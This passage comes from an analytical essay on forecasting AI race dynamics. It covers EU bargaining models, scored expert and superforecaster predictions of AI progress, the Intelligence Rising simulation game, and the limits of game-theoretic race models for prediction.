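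The contributors then applied competing models to the same data. Some models represented the formal procedure, including who can propose, amend or block a law. Others represented informal bargaining, in which governments pressure each other or trade support on one issue for support on another. The simplest, the compromise model, was a weighted mean like the one that gives 40 in the example.

The weighted mean was among the most accurate models, and the models of formal procedure generally did worse. Christopher Achen, one of the editors, offered a theoretical reason for the mean's accuracy. When failing to agree would be very bad for every actor, the weighted mean comes close to the Nash bargaining solution, a standard game-theoretic prediction of how bargainers divide the gains from a deal. The success of a simple average therefore doesn't discredit game theory as a whole, but it is a reason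 not to add detail about strategy unless that detail improves the forecast.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita later tested his old model and a new one on European Union data too. In *Predicting Policy Choices*, he describes the tests as especially demanding because influences such as vote trading shape many of the outcomes. But he was testing his own models on outcomes that were already known, so this is weaker evidence than forecasts made in advance.

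The condition that makes averages work in the EU is doubtful for an AI slowdown. EU governments meet constantly, need each other's support on the next issue, and usually prefer some law to none. The United States and China have no treaty limiting AI and may be content without one. If C in the example leaves the negotiations, the outcome isn't 40, and neither the mean nor the median gives the probability of that. The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma at least address whether a party will leave.

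### Scored forecasts about AI

One of the few scored records of AI forecasts comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 for subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting contests. In 2025 the institute scored the questions whose outcomes were known by then. Three were about how well AI would do on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Another was about whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

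The experts had given the actual results on these four questions an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad alone, the experts' average was 8.6% and the superforecasters' was 2.3%.

A common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95. Both groups underestimated AI progress in general, not just on this question. The superforecasters' skill at other subjects did not prevent this, and the experts' knowledge of the field helped only somewhat.

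Sarma and colleagues note that between 2022 and 2023, the median survey forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the forecast for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. If the earlier forecasts had been unbiased, new information should have pushed them later about as often as earlier. A shift this large within a year suggests that the older dates were too late, though it could also reflect a change of mood after ChatGPT's release.

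This bias would matter to anyone using the models of Abraham and colleagues or of Sytsma and Moon, in which an agreement becomes fragile once AGI is close. An expert who thinks AGI is ten years away when it is two would judge the agreement much safer than it is.

The tournament's four questions were about what AI can do. Whether a government will restrict AI is a question closer to Green's conflicts, so accuracy on the tournament's questions doesn't guarantee accuracy in predicting government decisions.

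### Intelligence Rising

Researchers have also used role-playing to explore the AI race. In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play the United States, China and technology companies such as Alphabet or Tencent. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

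Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and decides how to spend its research capacity. It can keep either choice secret. The facilitator then decides what happens based on scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength. Teams that reach the most advanced AI roll dice to find out whether it is safe, and earlier work on safety improves the odds that it is.

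To collect the lessons, the facilitators each wrote down what policymakers need to know, what patterns recurred, and how their own views had changed. Beforehand, they could reread notes they had made after 17 of the games. Alexander Saeri, who later led the Delphi study of 272 experts, then ran a session in which they grouped and discussed their answers. The elicitation involved three experts, who had also designed the game and co-written the paper.

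The companies nearly always raced when their research was public. Teams seldom agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together, and when they did, at least one usually broke the agreement. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first, a danger that Katzke and Futerman describe. Last-minute talks mostly failed. The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification.

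Some of these patterns follow from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and one lesson they draw is that governments react too slowly. The frequent betrayals near the end may have a similar cause. Players know that the game is about to end and that nobody can punish them afterwards, as in the last quarters of Sytsma and Moon's model. The betrayals would be misleading evidence about a real race unless it had a similarly clear end.

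Other patterns are more informative because the rules did not require them. The Chinese government and Chinese company teams often sat together and planned as one, although the facilitators had presented them as separate. The American teams also cooperated but deceived each other more often.

This may reflect the players' picture of China as much as China itself. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, and eight were fully remote. Many players worked on AI or were training to do so, and all the conference games were held at effective altruism events, where concern about AI risk is common. The longer preprint, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), adds that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

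One later development, Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order, did fit the game's results. The preprint warns that American elections disrupt long-term AI policy, particularly when power moves to the right. But the 2024 Republican platform had already promised the repeal, so it was predictable without the game.

Green's results don't show that Intelligence Rising can forecast, though both use role-playing. In Green's studies, many separate groups played the same dispute and chose from a fixed list of outcomes, so their predictions could be scored as right or wrong. Intelligence Rising is open-ended and was designed mainly to teach. Its facilitators report what tended to happen in the games, not how likely it is in reality. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* finds little evidence that foresight methods generally work, and little interest in checking.

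### Forecasts from models of the AI race

None of the AI race models described so far, from 2013 to 2026, has produced a scorable forecast about real companies or governments. The closest example is Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model of their own experiment, which matched people's choices poorly when it assumed strong imitation.

The race models mostly lack measured inputs and a single predicted outcome. Suppose a panel estimates the yearly hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model before anyone knows what the companies will do. It gives a 30% chance that the hazard is below the lower cutoff, where only racing can last, a 50% chance that it is between the cutoffs, where either racing or pacing can last, and a 20% chance that it is above the upper cutoff, where only pacing can last. The chance of pacing is then between 20% and 70%. If the companies went on to race, the squared error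 would be 0.04 for a forecast of 20% and 0.49 for a forecast of 70%, and the model gives no basis for choosing between them. Experts would also have to judge how likely the companies are to trust each other.

Forecasting only the direction of a change takes fewer numbers. If a leading developer split into two companies that shared its resources, the model of Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that less would go to safety. Polborn's earlier model implies more caution, provided that the companies value winning no more than avoiding a catastrophe. Outside evaluators who recorded the developer's safety spending and release restrictions before the split, and each company's afterward, would have evidence against one of the two models.
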